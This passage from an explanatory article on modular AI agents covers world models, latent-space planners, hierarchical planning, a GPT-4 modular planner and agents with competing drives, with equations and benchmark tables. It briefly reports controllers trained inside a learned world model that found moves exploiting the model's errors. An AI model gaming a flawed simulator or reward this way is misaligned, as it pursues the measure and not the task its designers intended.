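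A reflex to move towards its charger may not always help a robot recharge. If the reflex bypasses the planner, the robot may keep driving into a glass door with the charger on the other side. But the chicks were less than three weeks old and had hardly walked before the experiment, so the results don't establish how well an experienced animal, or a machine with a good world model, could override such a reflex.

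### Habits that outlast their purpose

Learned behaviour can also persist when it no longer serves an animal's aims. Psychologists test for this by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. They give it the lever again but withhold the food, so that it can't learn anything new from the result. A rat that presses to get the food will press less, but after long practice many rats keep pressing at much the same rate.

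Greenstreet and colleagues' repetition signal could explain why habits persist after a reward loses its value. If a stored link between a sound and a movement contains no record of the reward, a change in the reward's value can't weaken it directly. They cite work on the primate counterpart of the tail of the striatum, where such links survived more than 100 days without any reward. They think this stability may be useful, because a few unlucky trials won't erase a link that has worked for months. The signal's role in habits is still partly a proposal, since they didn't test whether the mice carried on after the reward became less attractive. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats.

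Habits and plans generally use different parts of the striatum, so one brain can contain an up-to-date evaluation of an action and an old tendency to perform it. The kitchen robot's habits can go out of date in the same way. The habit and the plan once served the same objective, and they conflict only when the objective or the world changes faster than the habit does.

Engineers can delete a machine's habit or retrain it from the planner whenever the cost weights change, a remedy that animals lack. But they first have to notice that the habit is out of date, which is difficult if it still produces the right action in most situations.

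## Experiments with world models, critics and planners

Researchers who build an artificial agent decide in advance what each module learns from, and can then measure how often the whole system reaches its goal. Neuroscientists have to work out afterwards what each part of the brain contributes, because animals develop drives, habits and plans together. The experiments on artificial agents have mostly used video games, simulations and tests with a single robot arm.

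### Learning inside a dream

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes one of the best-known early examples, an agent that drove a simulated racing car. The agent had three modules, trained one after another. The vision module learned to compress each video frame into a short list of numbers from which it could rebuild the frame. The memory module learned to predict the next list from the current list and the agent's action, which makes it a world model. Only the controller, which chose the steering and speed, learned from the score. The controller had 867 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 4 million in the vision module.

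Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller to dodge fireballs in a game that existed only in the memory module's predictions. The controller could then play the real game. But some controllers learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, which didn't work in the real game. Adding randomness to the predictions made such tricks harder to find. Byrnes later raised the same problem about LeCun's planner.

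### How Dreamer trains its modules

Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed this approach in a series of agents. PlaNet (2019) used a learned world model to search for good actions, and Dreamer (2020) added an actor and a critic that learned from imagined experience. The third version of Dreamer, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and the control of simulated robots, with the same settings. It also collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

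Hafner and colleagues tested which learning signals mattered to the third version's world model. Performance fell much further when they stopped it from learning to reconstruct images than when they stopped it from learning to predict rewards and values. This fits LeCun's expectation that an agent would learn most of what it knows from prediction.

For Dreamer 4, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, made the diamond task harder by not letting the agent practise in the game at all. A half-trained robot can do damage, so they wanted a method that learns from recordings alone. They used 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft and trained the agent in three phases:

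1. One network learned to compress the video. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next compressed frames from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. They added an actor, which learned to copy what people did during a given task, and a reward model, which learned to predict when the task would bring a reward.
3. The actor practised inside the world model. The reward model scored the imagined play, and a critic learned to estimate the rewards still to come. Only the actor and the critic changed in this phase.

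The critic's training target for each imagined step is

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}],

where r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the critic's own estimate, and λ sets how much weight the target gives to the rest of the imagined game. The actor learns from whether the target is above or below the critic's estimate but ignores the size of the difference, so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate the others. A penalty also keeps the actor fairly close to the human play it copied.

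The discount factor γ is 0.997 per step, and there are 20 steps in a second. A reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away therefore counts for 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, of its value. An experienced player needs about 24,000 steps to find a diamond, so at the start the reward would count for practically nothing. Hafner and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the game into 20 tasks, each with its own reward. During the test they gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks that led to a diamond, so it had to work out how to do each task but not what order to do them in.

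Dreamer 4's actor, critic, reward model and world model have separate functions but share one large network, so its construction is only partly modular. The actor can use everything the world model represents, but the world model's predictions depend on the agent's actions and never directly on its task. When training these predictions, the researchers also excluded recordings they had selected for successful play, because these could have made the world model too optimistic. Both choices guard against the world model learning to predict outcomes that favor the agent's goal, a risk that LeCun's design shares.

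In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time and an iron one 29 per cent of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7 per cent of games, and no earlier agent had done this by learning from recordings alone. OpenAI's earlier agent, which learned from about 100 times as much data, made sticks in 53 per cent of games and seldom got further. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, made the iron pickaxe in 11 per cent.

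To see what each phase contributed, the researchers tested an actor that had finished phase 2 but never practised in imagination. It was slower than the full agent and succeeded less often, and the gap was wider for items that were harder to make. It still did better than the actor built on Gemma 3, which had also learned by copying people. Learning to predict the video had apparently taught the network things useful for acting.

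The researchers tested the world model separately by having a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. However, the model remembers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed. When the researchers hid the recorded actions for all but 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model still predicted the effects of actions with most of its accuracy. This supports LeCun's view that a machine can learn much of its world model by watching.

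The updated version of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Dreamer 4's world model is more accurate than its predecessors but slower to run. The speed matters mainly in training, because Dreamer's actor doesn't simulate the future when it plays the real game. Dreamer uses its world model to practise, then acts reactively, which LeCun calls Mode-1.

### Planning towards a picture

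Planners built on JEPAs, which predict latent states rather than pixels, have no trained actor. They search for new actions every time they move, as in LeCun's Mode-2. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained two modules without rewards. The first, a perception module, learned from more than a million hours of internet video to predict the latent description of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze it and trained the second, a world model, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, some of which showed failed attempts.

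To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the result. The perception module turns this picture into a latent state z_g, and the planner looks for the movements a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁.

P is the state that the world model predicts after T movements, s is the arm's current position, z is the latent state of the current camera image, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The planner draws many random sequences of movements, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, draws new sequences similar to them, and repeats. The robot makes only the first movement, of at most about 13 centimetres, before it plans again.

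Assran and colleagues tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to the training data. It moved the hand to within 4 centimetres of the place shown in the picture. To pick up an object and put it somewhere else, the system needed people to supply three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. It aimed for the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, and switched between them whether or not the gripper was holding anything.

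Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a much smaller system, with 15 million adjustable numbers, in a few hours on one graphics processor. Its perception module and world model learn together from

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

The first term is the error between the predicted latent state and the actual one. SIGReg penalises latent states that don't spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. This prevents collapse, in which every image gets the same state. An earlier system that also trained both modules together needed seven terms, which made it hard to tune.

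LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a planner built on a large pretrained vision model. It also learned some physics. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but much less when a colour suddenly changed.

In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that LeWorldModel succeeded 91 per cent of the time at moving between two rooms, 82 per cent at controlling a two-jointed arm called Reacher, 71 per cent at moving a cube, and 85 per cent at Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Searching less made little difference. The system solved 88 per cent of Push-T tasks with half as much search and 74 per cent of cube tasks with about an eighth as much. These differences are small enough to be chance, but the results suggest that too little search did not cause most of the remaining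 failures.

The distance to the goal matters much more. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Latent Space* that LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T fell from 56 per cent when the goal was 50 steps away to 20 per cent when it was 100 steps away.

### Why distant goals are hard

One reason is that small errors build up when the world model makes predictions from its own earlier predictions. Zhao and colleagues describe the growth with the inequality

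e_{h+1} ≤ Le_h + ε,

where e_h is the error after h steps, ε is the largest error the model can add in one step, and L is how much one step can magnify an error that is already there. If ε is 0.1 and L is 1.2, the error can be at most 0.1 after one step but as much as 2.6 after ten.

The other reason is that the best route may lead away from the goal at first. Suppose a robot has to move a cup from the left side of a table to the right, and the goal picture shows both the cup and the hand on the right. The hand is already there but the cup isn't, so the distance to the picture starts at 5. It rises to 7 when the hand reaches left for the cup and falls to 0 when both are on the right. A planner that can't predict past the rise to 7 will leave the hand where it is.

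*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) addresses both problems by adding a second world model that takes longer steps. This model uses macro-actions, each of which summarises a sequence of movements in a few numbers. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal picture. The first predicted state along the way then becomes the goal for the lower planner, which searches for the individual movements.

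The researchers tested this on a real robot arm and compared it with V-JEPA 2's planner. Both systems had the same kind of lower world model, trained on the same recordings, and received only one picture of the final result.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |

Here the upper level worked out its own subgoals, which is part of the job LeCun gave to the configurator, whereas V-JEPA 2 had needed people to supply the intermediate pictures. A robot model called π₀.₅, which received its goals in words and had about 77 times as much training data, succeeded 68 per cent of the time with the cup and 36 per cent with the box.

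The two-level system failed mostly through near misses and misjudged depth, perhaps because the upper level's subgoals left out details that the hand needed. Still, the upper level's longer steps reduced the build-up of errors. To predict two seconds ahead, the lower model needed up to 16 consecutive predictions, while the upper model needed one. The lower model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond a second and a half.

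### H-JEPA's chain of subgoals

Both levels of the two-level system describe the world with the same latent states, while H-JEPA gives each level its own. One of its tests is Visual AntMaze, a simulated maze with a four-legged robot called an ant. The lowest level represents the ant's position and the pose of its legs. Higher levels still represent the position accurately, but they lose much of the leg pose. This difference emerged in training because each higher level learned to predict further ahead, and the legs move too quickly to be predictable over long periods.

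Planning starts at the top, where the planner chooses macro-actions that minimise the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal:

‖ẑ_H − g‖².

Here ẑ_H is the state that the top level predicts after H of its own steps, and g is the goal picture as the top level represents it. The first state on the best route, ẑ₁*, becomes the subgoal for the level below. That level tries out its own actions, predicts the resulting state ẑ, and uses the upper level's encoder E to translate this state into the upper level's terms. It then minimises

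‖E(ẑ) − ẑ₁*‖².

The first state on each level's best route becomes the subgoal for the next level down, and the lowest level produces commands for the legs. The ant carries out the first few commands, and then all the levels plan again.

Suppose the top level represented only the ant's position on a grid, and the goal was at (8, 6). The planner scores each route by the squared distance between its predicted end and the goal. This is 1² + 0² = 1 for a route ending at (7, 6) and 3² + 4² = 25 for one ending at (5, 2), so the planner picks the first. If that route begins by going to (2, 1), this point becomes the subgoal for the level below. A movement ending at (2, 2) has a squared distance of 1 from the subgoal, and one ending at (4, 1) has a squared distance of 4. The lower level therefore picks (2, 2), although (4, 1) is closer to the final goal. It follows the subgoal because the route may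 have to go round a wall. Only the top level compares its plan directly with the final goal. In the real system each latent state is a list of several hundred numbers, but the calculation is the same.

*H-JEPA* reports how well systems with one to four levels performed on 50 tasks in each of four simulated environments. The one-level system is LeWorldModel.

| Environment | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
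|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms with a moving distraction | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Moving a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 0.7% |

The three-level system solved 73 per cent of the AntMaze tasks, while LeWorldModel solved 18 per cent using more computation for planning. To find out why, the researchers built hierarchies of the same depth in which all levels shared one latent space. On AntMaze, the three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as the shared-space version. Its advantage was smaller with the cube, and it had almost none in the four rooms or on Push-T. When the researchers removed the subgoals but kept the upper levels' measure of distance, the lowest level had to plan the whole route alone, and the three-level system solved at most 22 per cent of the AntMaze tasks. The large gain on AntMaze therefore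 depended on combining subgoals with a suitable way to measure progress towards them.

Extra levels can also ruin a system, as they did on Push-T. The researchers think the likely cause is a shortage of training data. Each training example has to come from a single recording, and a deeper hierarchy needs longer examples. The four-level system needed clips of at least 121 steps, while the average Push-T recording had 125. It therefore received 14 per cent as many training examples as the one-level system, and the three-level system received 58 per cent. Everything in Push-T also changes at a similar speed, so the upper levels had few fast details to leave out.

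The levels may also learn best from different kinds of experience. In a two-level version trained one level at a time, the ant reached the goal in 67 per cent of tasks when the lower level had learned from random exploration and the upper level from purposeful journeys. When the researchers swapped the two sets of recordings, it succeeded in 2 per cent. When they trained both levels together on a mixture, it succeeded in 54 per cent. Training modules separately has the advantage that each can learn from the experience that suits it, though the researchers tested this only in this maze.

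Zhao and colleagues also found that separate latent spaces help. Their planner uses one space for the route and another for the movements. Near the end, it ignores the upper level and compares the current state with the goal image in detail, because otherwise it might stop at a state that matches the goal only at the upper level. Over five tasks with goals 100 steps away, it succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38.6 per cent for LeWorldModel.

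### Who supplies the goal

None of these systems has all the modules in LeCun's design.

| System | Perception | World model | Cost or reward | Critic | Actor | Configurator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Models | Image compressor | Memory module | Game score | None | Learned policy | None |
| Dreamer 4 | Video compressor | One | Learned reward model | Yes | Learned policy | People list the tasks |
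| V-JEPA 2 | Frozen video encoder | One | Distance from a goal picture | None | Search | People supply subgoal pictures |
| LeWorldModel | Encoder trained with the world model | One | Distance from a goal picture | None | Search | None |
| Two-level planner | One encoder for both levels | Two | Distance from a goal picture | None | Search at both levels | Upper level sets subgoals |
| H-JEPA | One encoder per level | One per level | Distance from a goal picture | None | Search at every level | Upper levels set subgoals |

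None of them has the short-term memory LeCun proposed either; at most they keep a window of recent frames or a running summary. The biggest omission is the intrinsic cost, since the JEPA planners' only objective is to match a picture that a person supplies.

An outside program also decides when the agents stop. In the H-JEPA experiments, the ant had 350 steps to reach its goal, and the arm that moved the cube had 30. The planner looked less far ahead as the steps ran out. The experiments therefore show that separately designed modules can pursue one goal together, but not that a system can choose its own goals or pursue one indefinitely.

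The tasks these systems perform are bounded only by how people run them, because the cost function doesn't specify when to stop. Suppose someone left V-JEPA 2's planner running after the cup was in place. If a person then moved the cup, the distance to the goal picture would rise again, and the planner would search for movements to put the cup back. The task would then be open-ended, even with the same modules and cost function.

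LeWorldModel partly meets Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, which is whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. It plans again from each new image, so it can correct for a block that slides too far. But its world model doesn't change during planning. If the table became permanently slippery, the world model would keep making the same wrong predictions, and the planner would keep correcting for them afterwards, until someone retrained the model.

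### When better predictions don't give better plans

Each world model learns to reduce its prediction error, but Min, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* that a smaller error may not lead to better plans. In one experiment, they removed the term that keeps LeWorldModel's latent states spread out. The prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but the system succeeded less often on every task. The latent states had collapsed, which made them very easy to predict but meant that the distance between them was no longer very informative.

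The same thing can happen in a milder form without a collapse, because ranking plans correctly matters more to a planner than predicting their exact outcomes. Suppose the goal is at 10 on a line, and the planner must choose between two plans.

| | Plan A ends at | Plan B ends at | Mean squared error | Plan closer to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 2 | 4 | | B |
| World model 1 | 7 | 9 | 25 | B |
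| World model 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | A |

The second world model has less than a tenth of the error, but it leads the planner to the wrong choice. Min and colleagues separate the two kinds of mistake by writing the mean squared error as

‖p̄ − z̄‖² + mean of ‖r̂ⱼ − rⱼ‖².

The first term is the error in the average result of all the plans, where p̄ is the average prediction and z̄ is the average actual result. The second is the error in how each plan j differs from the average. World model 1 makes only the first kind of error, and world model 2 makes only the second. An error in the average can still mislead a planner, for example by moving the predictions past the goal. If the goal were at 5, world model 1 would make plan A look better, although plan B would actually end closer to it.

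Min and colleagues measured the error in the average and the error in the differences between plans for four types of world model on four tasks, with 300 possible plans for each of 256 starting positions. The error in the average was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. They then used the actual results to correct one kind of error at a time. In six of those 14 cases, correcting the differences produced better rankings and better top-ranked plans than correcting the average, although it left a larger total error. In a separate test in which LeWorldModel carried out the selected actions, correcting the average helped more on Push-T and Reacher. So there is no simple rule about which error engineers should fix first.

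Planning can also fail because the cost function ranks plans poorly. Min and colleagues tested this in LeWorldModel by measuring the latent distance to the goal image from each plan's actual result instead of its predicted one. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.98 on Reacher and from 0.19 to 0.63 on Push-T. On the cube task it stayed near zero, so even perfect predictions wouldn't have helped the planner choose among these plans. LeWorldModel can still solve many cube tasks. The plans in this test came from the last round of a search, so they may have been too similar for the latent distance to separate.

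H-JEPA had a related problem with real robot videos. The background differed between videos but stayed the same within each one, which made it much easier to predict than the arm. The perception module learned to represent the room and leave out the robot, and the resulting plans were no better than keeping the arm still. The researchers fixed this by also training the module to infer the action taken between two successive states, which it could do only if the states included the arm. LeCun's design could have the same problem.

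Min and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel's predictor 72 times with six different objectives. None of the new objectives they tested with the full planner produced a clear gain over ordinary training. On Reacher, one objective reduced the error in the differences between plans by about 8 per cent, but the success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, a change within the margin of error.

On Push-T, more of the ordinary training lowered success by 6.6 points because the predictor had learned to underestimate the effects of the agent's actions. If a model can't predict whether a push will send the block left or right, it can reduce its squared error by predicting that the block will hardly move. This gives the planner less basis for choosing between pushes. Since improving a module by its own measure can make the agent worse at reaching its goal, engineers need to test a new world model together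 with the cost and the planner that will use it.

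## Experiments that remove modules or give each its own goal

Improving a world model tests how well one module fits the others. A harsher test, called an ablation, is to remove a module from a working system and measure how much worse the system performs. Researchers have done this with a planner made of language-model calls. They can also give each module a different goal and check whether the whole system still behaves sensibly, as they have with a simulated creature that has several bodily needs.

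### Six jobs for one language model

In 2023, language models could often do each part of planning but had trouble combining the parts. A model might plan a route between two rooms with no door between them, even though it could answer correctly if asked whether the rooms were connected. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) tried to fix this by dividing the work among six modules in a system called the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP). A later version of the paper, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

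| Module | Job | Brain region with a similar role |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Sets a subgoal on the way to the goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes actions | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects actions that break the rules and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Predicts the state after an action | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
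| Orchestrator | Decides whether the plan has reached the subgoal or goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

Each module in MAP is a separate call to the same model, GPT-4, with its own instructions and at most three examples. The modules therefore have different functions but were not trained separately. Each call receives text, returns a short answer and stops, so on its own it is a bounded service. A short program passes the answers from one call to the next until the plan reaches the goal or its maximum length. MAP is a small, deliberate example of Drexler's point that services can combine into an agent.

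### One puzzle, call by call

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. Mondal and colleagues turned it into text so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on descriptions of the puzzle in its training data. Lists A, B and C replace the pegs, and the numbers 0, 1 and 2 replace the discs. A number can move only from the right-hand end of one list to the right-hand end of another, and only if it is larger than every number already there. Suppose all three numbers start in list A and have to end up in list C, in ascending order. MAP then works as follows:

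1. The task decomposer sets a subgoal. Since 0 has to reach C first, and 1 and 2 are in its way, the subgoal is to have 0 in A and both other numbers in B.
2. The orchestrator compares the lists with the subgoal and finds that they don't match yet.
3. The actor proposes two moves, 2 to B and 2 to C.
4. The monitor checks both moves against the rules. If a move broke one, the monitor would explain the mistake and the actor would try again.
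5. The predictor writes out the lists that would result from each move.
6. The actor, monitor and predictor repeat their work from each predicted position, which produces four sequences of two moves.
7. The evaluator estimates how far each sequence ends from the subgoal.
8. The program adds the first move of the best sequence to the plan and continues from the predicted position.

The best sequence moves 2 to C and then 1 to B, which leaves one move to the subgoal. Any sequence that starts by moving 2 to B ends at least two moves away, so an accurate evaluator leads MAP to choose C. If every call succeeds, MAP reaches the subgoal in three moves and the goal in four more, for a total of seven, the fewest possible. All these moves happen in predicted positions, as in LeCun's Mode-2, and MAP outputs the plan only after it reaches the goal.

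### How MAP compared with simpler methods

Mondal and colleagues compared MAP with five other ways of using GPT-4. In the first three, they asked it for a solution directly, gave it solved examples, or gave it solved examples with the reasoning written out. In "debate", several copies with the same role discussed their answers. "Tree of thoughts" searched through partial solutions, but it combined proposing with predicting, combined checking with evaluating, and had no module for subgoals. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved.

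| Task | Direct request | Examples | Written reasoning | Debate | Tree of thoughts | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, three numbers | 11 | 46 | 42 | 25 | 6 | 74 |
| Hanoi, four numbers | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Four-step route between rooms | 20 | 42 | 47 | 39 | 50 | 95 |
| Route after a door closes | 54 | 38 | 69 | 38 | 33 | 85 |
| Route after rewards change | 31 | 54 | 54 | 46 | 36 | 48 |
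| Delivery by truck and plane | 7 | 12 | 17 | 16 | – | 24 |
| Stacking blocks under misleading names | 0.2 | 8 | 11 | 7 | – | 27 |

The delivery and block problems come from the PlanBench benchmark. Tree of thoughts was too expensive to run on all of them, but it did much worse than MAP on a sample. MAP's advantage was smaller on questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. MAP answered 88 per cent of these correctly, compared with 85 per cent for written reasoning and 87 per cent for people.

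The closed-door and changed-reward tasks are close to Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, because they change what the system's actions lead to. MAP adapted well when one door closed and another opened, but less well when the larger reward moved to a different room, where it did no better than simpler methods. There were only 13 problems of each kind, so the gap between 48 and 54 per cent is less than one problem. Still, adapting better to a new map than to a new goal is a little like the behaviour of a rat that keeps pressing a lever after it no longer wants the food.

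### What happened without each module

Mondal and colleagues ran the ablations on the three-number puzzle.

| Version | Puzzles solved | Moves that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAP | 74% | 0% |
| No task decomposer | 50% | 0% |
| No search through future moves | 32% | 0% |
| No monitor | 27% | 31% |

Without the monitor, MAP broke the rules about as often as GPT-4 did when asked directly (30 per cent). The other modules evidently didn't take over the monitor's job, although the same language model ran all of them and each had the rules in its instructions.

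The three removals lowered MAP's score by 24, 42 and 47 percentage points. These drops total 113 points, more than the 74 that the intact system scored, so the modules' contributions can't simply add up. A good subgoal, for example, is of little use if the planner makes illegal moves on the way to it. One would expect this dependence if the modules formed a single planner rather than a set of independent aids.

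The study didn't remove the actor, predictor, evaluator or orchestrator one at a time, but an analysis of six failures in one run of 24 puzzles suggests where MAP was weak. In all six, it made moves that brought it no closer to the subgoal, and in five it returned to a position it had already visited. The actor and evaluator made mistakes in every failure and the task decomposer in two, while the monitor, predictor and orchestrator made none.

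### Brain-like division or extra computation?

MAP used far more computation than a single request. On the three-number puzzle, it made about 149 calls and used about 109,000 input tokens (words or parts of words), while written reasoning took one call and about 1,300 tokens. A version that reused the answers to repeated questions needed 42 calls and solved 77 per cent of the puzzles.

Making more calls does not by itself improve results. Tree of thoughts made about 46 calls and wrote almost three times as much text as the efficient version of MAP, but solved only 6 per cent of the problems. It did no better with prompts taken from MAP. The instructions for MAP's task decomposer also included a known strategy for the puzzle, but the best of the simpler methods improved only to 50 per cent when given the same strategy.

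A fairer rival would be GPT-4 with several attempts and a program that checks them. The efficient MAP wrote about as much text as six or seven answers with written reasoning, which were right 42 per cent of the time. If six attempts succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − 0.58⁶ ≈ 0.96,

and a few lines of code can recognise a correct solution. Real attempts would tend to fail on the same hard puzzles, so the true figure would be lower. But until someone runs this comparison, it is hard to say how much of MAP's advantage comes from dividing the work and how much from trying more possibilities and discarding the bad ones.

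It is even harder to attribute the results to the design's basis in the brain, because Mondal and colleagues didn't compare their division into modules with one that had no counterpart in the prefrontal cortex. They also point out that the actor, evaluator and predictor resemble the actor, critic and world model of ordinary reinforcement learning, and that they needed the monitor because language models tend to break rules. The ablations suggest that checking moves, looking ahead and setting subgoals help, whether or not those ideas came from the brain.

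MAP may help newer reasoning models less, because they write out long solutions before answering and can propose a move, detect a mistake and go back within one call. In the study, MAP's gain was larger with the stronger model. It improved on the best simpler method by 28 points with GPT-4 and by 21 with the weaker Llama 3 70B, but neither is a reasoning model. A useful test would compare a current reasoning model alone and inside MAP, using the same number of tokens. A separate monitor might still help, because a model may evaluate a move poorly after generating arguments for it.

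### One learner for each need

All of MAP's modules work towards the goal that a person gives them. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) instead gave each module a different goal. Their simulated creature lives on a grid with four resources, each most plentiful around a different point. It has four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, which each start at 0.5 and have a target of 5. A level rises when the creature steps onto a square that contains the matching resource, and otherwise falls by 0.004 per step. A level at its target would run out after 1,250 steps without the matching resource, so the creature can't stay in one place for good. It sees only the nine squares around it and its own four levels, and it has to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

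Dulberg and colleagues compared two designs of about the same size. In one, a single learner received a combined reward for all four needs. In the other, each need had its own learner, which saw everything but received a reward only for its own level. Learner i estimates Qᵢ(a), the future reward it can expect if the creature makes move a. The creature adds up the four estimates for each move and chooses the move with the highest total:

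a* = argmax [Q₁(a) + Q₂(a) + Q₃(a) + Q₄(a)].

Suppose only food and water matter. The food learner values a step north at 4 and a step south at 1, and the water learner values the same steps at 0 and 2. The totals are 4 for north and 3 for south, so the creature goes north. Once it has eaten, the food learner's values might drop to 1 and 0. The totals are then 1 for north and 2 for south, so the creature turns south towards the water.

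The rule for adding never changes, but urgent needs still tend to have more influence because each learner's reward is the fall in the squared distance between its level and its target. A rise from 3 below the target to 2 below gives a reward of 9 − 4 = 5, while a rise from 1 below to the target gives a reward of only 1.

### Why the divided creature explored better

Reinforcement learners usually have to make some random moves, or they may settle for the first decent strategy they find. The single learner did better when it made random moves for longer at the start. The divided learner did at least as well as the best single learners even when its random moves were limited to 1 per cent almost from the beginning.

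Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner's exploration helps the others. When the creature goes north for food, the water learner gets experience in a place it would never have chosen, and may find water there. Later, when the creature is thirsty, its search for water takes the food learner somewhere new. Each learner serves only its own need, but the needs become urgent at different times, so the creature keeps moving around.

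*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*PNAS*, 2023), the longer paper that followed, reports the same advantage in a variety of environments. It also reports that divided agents coped well as the number of needs increased. According to its supporting analysis, better exploration and more efficient representations of the world explain both this and the agents' robustness to changing environments.

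In the 2022 experiments, the researchers tested robustness by fixing one of the creature's levels at 20, a value it had never experienced, halfway through its life (step 15,000). The divided creature kept its other three levels steady, but the single learner's levels were badly disturbed and showed no clear recovery.

The reward formula may explain some of this difference. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from their targets, the single learner's reward was the fall in

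D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴).

When the other needs are satisfied, making up a shortage of 1 reduces D from 1 to 0, so the single learner's reward is 1, the same as a separate learner would get. But a level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target, which adds 15⁴, or 50,625, under the square root. Making up the same shortage then reduces D from √50,626 to √50,625, a reward of about 0.002, while the separate learner still gets 1. The interference removed almost all of the single learner's reward for looking after its other needs. Testing a single learner rewarded with the plain sum of the four separate rewards would have shown how much the division itself contributed, but the 2022 experiments didn't include one.

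### Separate goals and one course of action

The divided creature has no module whose goal is to keep all four levels healthy. It still behaves as one creature because it has one body and one rule for choosing moves. Since the rule compares totals, it can't produce the preference cycles that majority voting can.

LeCun's design also adds up drives, but it does so earlier, when it scores each predicted state. Dulberg and colleagues add up the learners' estimates of the future, which can lead to a different choice. Each learner is trained as if it alone will choose the next move, and four learners can't all have their way. For any position,

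the sum of each learner's best value ≥ the best total value of any single move.

The creature acts as a unit, but it doesn't always get the most for its needs as a whole. For example, a crossroads might have food worth 10 to the left and water worth 10 to the right. Each learner values the crossroads at 10, for a total of 20, although the next move can bring only 10. At another spot, one move would bring food and water worth 6 each, for a total of 12. Looking one move ahead, the creature would choose the crossroads for its higher total and get 10 instead of 12.

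The experiments probably kept this problem small by using a discount factor of 0.5 per step. A reward five steps later counted for about 3 per cent of its value, so overestimates of distant rewards had little effect. For the same reason, the experiments don't show how separate learners would perform when a plan takes hundreds of steps.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a further learner could replace the fixed sum and adjust the weight of each need. This could prevent some bad compromises, but the new learner would need its own reward. If that reward measured the health of the whole creature, the system would again have a single objective, now at a higher level. LeCun's configurator also raises the question of what objective the higher-level learner should have. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* describes a more common arrangement, in which an upper controller sets a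 lower one's goal and the overall objective keeps priority, much as in H-JEPA.

The creature's task also has no natural end. Its levels never stop falling, so its learners, which each have a separate goal, would keep looking for food and water until someone ended the simulation. MAP, by contrast, stops when the orchestrator determines that the plan has reached the goal or, on the three-number puzzle, after ten moves.

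### Combining reflexes, habits and plans

Controllers can also differ in how they choose actions, as an animal's reflexes, habits and plans do. An engineer who builds several controllers into one machine has to decide how they share control. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes letting one controller act at each step or combining the preferences of several.

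*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) uses blending. Four controllers, for stabilising, avoiding, approaching and exploring, each propose a movement ãⱼ and a priority pⱼ. An arbiter turns the priorities into weights that add up to 1 and averages the proposals:

αⱼ = exp(pⱼ) / Σ exp(pₖ), and ā = Σ αⱼãⱼ.

Averaging controllers' proposals can be dangerous. If a robot is heading for a pole and two controllers with the same priority propose −1 (left) and +1 (right), the average is 0 and the robot drives into the pole. Dulberg and colleagues' creature avoids this because it picks one of four moves and never mixes them. In the insect-inspired design, a command centre sends the same signals to all four controllers, which should make such clashes less likely.

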